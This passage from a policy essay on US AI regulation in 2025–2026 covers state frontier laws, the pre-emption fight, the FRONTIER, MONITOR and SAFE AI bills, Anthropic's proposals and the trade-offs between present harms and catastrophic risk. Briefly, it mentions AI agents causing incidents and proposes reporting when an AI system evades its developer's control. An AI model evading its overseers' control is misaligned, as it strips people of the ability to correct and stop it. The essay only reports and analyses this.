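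Companies can accept such laws more easily than SB 1047. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, and the leading developers were already writing them.

The laws do little directly for people who put present harms first, because of how legislators defined catastrophic risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that under the state laws such a risk has to involve death, serious injury or property damage from a "single incident". SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or $1 billion in damage. Suppose hiring software wrongly rejected 200,000 women, and each lost $10,000 in wages. Their $2 billion in losses would not qualify, because lost wages are not property damage and the rejections would be 200,000 separate decisions rather than one incident.

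The phrase "single incident" also excludes Kasirzadeh's gradual route to catastrophe. A federal draft of June 2026 left that phrase out. So the wording of a definition can matter as much to the two sides as the choice of measure.

### Who may regulate

Federal law can override state law, which is called pre-emption. In 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, and his allies tried to block state regulation of AI without replacing it with federal rules. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes a Senate committee's plan to make broadband grants conditional on states accepting a ten-year moratorium on regulating AI.

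Justen calls the alliance against the moratorium a "horseshoe coalition". Steve Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul opposed it alongside Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. In July 2025 the Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 to 1. That margin overstates support for state regulation, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

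The moratorium threatened state laws on children's safety, discrimination, musicians' voices and frontier models, so anyone who valued one of these had a reason to oppose it. The allies did not have to agree on which of AI's harms mattered most, because blocking a measure takes much less agreement than writing one. Justen records that the coalition also stayed together that November, when more than 290 state lawmakers signed letters against adding pre-emption to a defence bill. Trump then signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.

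In June 2026, US Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would pre-empt state laws for three years in exchange for federal duties on frontier developers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a single framework would protect Americans and support innovation.

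Both sides objected. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology firms, told the Washington Examiner that the draft traded away "child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws for nothing in return". Brendan Steinhauser runs a safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, but he made a similar point. ArcaMax quotes him as saying that states had already done "far more" on child safety and consumer protection. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but argues that its pre-emption makes it harmful on balance.

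Haworth may have overstated the threat. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, the draft would have left in place generally applicable laws and rules for companion chatbots, but could have overridden the three states' frontier AI laws. If that reading is right, people worried about catastrophe had more to lose than she did.

Trahan and Obernolte's next version made that division plainer. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would stop states from adding new duties on developers over catastrophic frontier risks (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would generally leave states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI. A state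 could still require audits of hiring software but not, for instance, new audits of frontier developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the bill as an improvement on the earlier proposal but said it needed critical changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

Consumer groups stayed in the coalition even though the states' consumer laws were fairly safe and they had less need of it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders with three demands: safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and no pre-emption of stronger state laws. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen signed the letter alongside the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, although its subject was catastrophe. It left further rules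 on children's chatbots to a list of other measures that "deserve Congress's attention", and it did not mention discrimination.

By December, none of the three main federal bills would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift". The coalition can take some credit, but a summer of incidents with AI agents had also alarmed legislators. The shift may have lost the revised FRONTIER Act some support, since Obernolte is not formally a sponsor.

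### The federal bills of late 2026

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

- **FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised).** Independent organisations would verify models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff).** A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, which amounts to a licence.
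- **SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft).** Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and models would have to meet government standards. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of this would start only after 18 months.

The SAFE draft is the only one with sponsors from both parties, and they give different reasons for supporting it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs, a Democrat, says that "no industry gets to police itself", while Celeste Maloy, a Republican, likes the clear rules and the room for Utah to set its own. Schiff (2026) starts his case for regulation from a present harm, writing in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress failed on social media and cannot fail again on a technology that may threaten humanity.

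None of the provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe deals with discrimination, surveillance or working conditions. For people who put these harms first, the bills' main benefit is that they leave state laws in place. The SAFE draft may offer more, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A woman wrongly rejected by an employer's AI agent is a third party, and the discrimination was presumably unintended. But she would probably have to show that a frontier model made the decision, and much hiring software is simpler.

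Some politicians address both kinds of harm, though not always in one bill. Jacobs and her co-sponsor Don Beyer had earlier introduced a separate bill on how companies build and train their models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency*, 2026). *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) presents Senator Maria Cantwell's six principles as a response to "catastrophic risks and other AI harms". Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet department to police the industry, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

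### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a plan called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures are meant to prevent catastrophe, and people who put present harms first would benefit only indirectly, through closer scrutiny of a few powerful firms.

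Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", which happens when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The waiting period doesn't fit this charge well, because the company with the strongest model gives up the most by waiting to use it. The cost of assessments fits it better, since a large company can afford them more easily than a small one.

Critics also had in mind an earlier Anthropic proposal, a draft bill that the company had circulated and Politico published in October. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*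 that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said it would revise the draft.

Anthropic's critics accuse it of regulatory capture for opposite reasons. Sacks fears strict rules that would shut out its rivals, while Hashim feared weak rules that would block stricter ones. In November, Émile Torres, the safety researcher Nate Soares and the accelerationist known as Beff Jezos all signed a statement accusing the company of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", although they probably could not have agreed on a bill themselves.

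### Sorting the measures

The table sorts the main demands by how well they combine.

| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against catastrophe | How the demands fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Show where systems hurt people | Reveal near misses | Serves both |
| Independent audits | Check software for bias | Check developers' safety claims | Serves both |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can expose abuses | Staff can expose concealed dangers | Serves both |
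| Liability | Compensates victims | Makes recklessness expensive | Serves both |
| Testing chatbots for harm to children | Protects users now | Little direct use | Serves one, costs the other little |
| Securing models against theft | Little direct use | Keeps dangerous systems from attackers | Serves one, costs the other little |
| Restricting open-weight models | May strengthen a few firms | Keeps control over dangerous systems | Demands collide |
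| Licensing frontier models | May strengthen a few firms | Stops dangerous releases | Demands collide |
| Dividing a regulator's staff | Wants inspectors for today's software | Wants testers for frontier models | Demands collide |

Some measures can serve both priorities, but only if legislators write them broadly. An incident law could require a report when an AI system contributes to a serious injury, evades its developer's control or unlawfully rejects more than 1,000 applicants. Existing frontier AI laws cover less than that. Audits serve both priorities less easily, because an auditor who can test résumé software for bias may know nothing about biological weapons.

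Liability works better for present harms than for catastrophes, because the threat of damages beyond what a company owns does nothing more to deter it. If an AI system killed a million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the developer would owe $10 trillion. Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion when its shares began trading, so a company of that size could pay only 13% of the damages. People who fear catastrophe therefore have a reason to want inspections before release as well as liability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that liability would give a developer's other obligations consequences, and that the hard part is turning it from a principle into a workable standard.

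### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Its developer cannot recall the copies, and users can train away its safeguards, so a shutdown order would come too late. SB 1047's shutdown duty applied only to models that developers directly controlled, which left copies in other people's hands unregulated.

Critics of concentrated power often like open models because researchers can examine them for bias and small firms can build on them without a large company's permission. But people use open image models to make sexual pictures of children, and of women without their consent. People who put present harms first therefore have reasons both for and against open models.

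This conflict comes mainly from disagreement about facts. Few people would defend releasing a particular open model for the sake of competition if everyone accepted that it would let a small group start a pandemic, and the case for restricting it would mostly disappear if everyone agreed that it added nothing to what attackers could already do. Between these two cases, people would still disagree about values, because they differ on how much extra danger is worth accepting to keep power from concentrating in a few hands. Interests also affect the argument, since some firms sell access to closed models and others profit when open ones spread. Both sides could at least learn which case they were in if the model were tested before its developer published the weights.

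### Licences and large firms

Suppose a licence costs $20 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork for each model. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, but 40% for one with $50 million. Exempting small firms solves only part of the problem. If the exemption ended at $500 million in revenue, the level at which the June draft required developers to publish safety frameworks, the licence would cost a company at that threshold 4% of its revenue, and a growing company might prefer to sell itself to a larger one before reaching it.

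Commercial interests drive much of this conflict. OpenAI once openly advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later helped fund Leading the Future, which began with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). A large firm can gain from licences that keep competitors out, or from having no rules at all, so its support for a bill is weak evidence of whether the bill is good.

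Whether a licence would reduce competition is a factual question. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories in the United States. With so few, the high cost of training a model may already keep most newcomers out, and a licence might exclude few others. If it did shut out a sixth competitor, the two sides would disagree about values. Someone who fears extinction might welcome fewer companies to watch, while someone who thinks private power is itself the harm would not. Legislators could reduce the conflict by paying for small developers' tests and enforcing competition law against the large ones.

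### The regulator's staff

A requirement to test every model works only if the agency responsible has the capacity to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, would need enough people and tools to keep pace with every frontier release.

Suppose an agency has 20 testers, each of whom works 45 weeks a year. Five developers release six models each, and every test occupies four people for six weeks. The 30 tests then take 720 person-weeks, or the full time of 16 testers, which leaves four for hiring software and everything else. If the developers double their pace, frontier testing alone needs 32 people. The agency must then delay releases, test less thoroughly or abandon its other work. (All these figures are invented.)

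This conflict is mostly about values, because the two advisers could accept every number and still disagree about what the last four testers should do. But the shortage of testers results from a decision about how much to spend. Twelve more testers at $300,000 each would cost $3.6 million, or $720,000 from each of the five developers. Skilled people may be harder to find than the money, since AI companies compete for the same specialists.

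The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would ease the shortage by using private verifiers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this approach, praises "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in an endorsement on Capitol Releases. But developers who choose and pay their own verifiers may choose lenient ones. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testing could be faster and more independent while there are so few laboratories to test.

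Another option is to give the two jobs to different agencies. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, and Hashim and Irwin note that the suit relied on consumer-protection law and didn't need a frontier regulator. Civil rights agencies could likewise audit hiring software with their own staff. The two advisers would then no longer compete for the same 20 testers, though their agencies would still compete for funding in the next state or federal budget.
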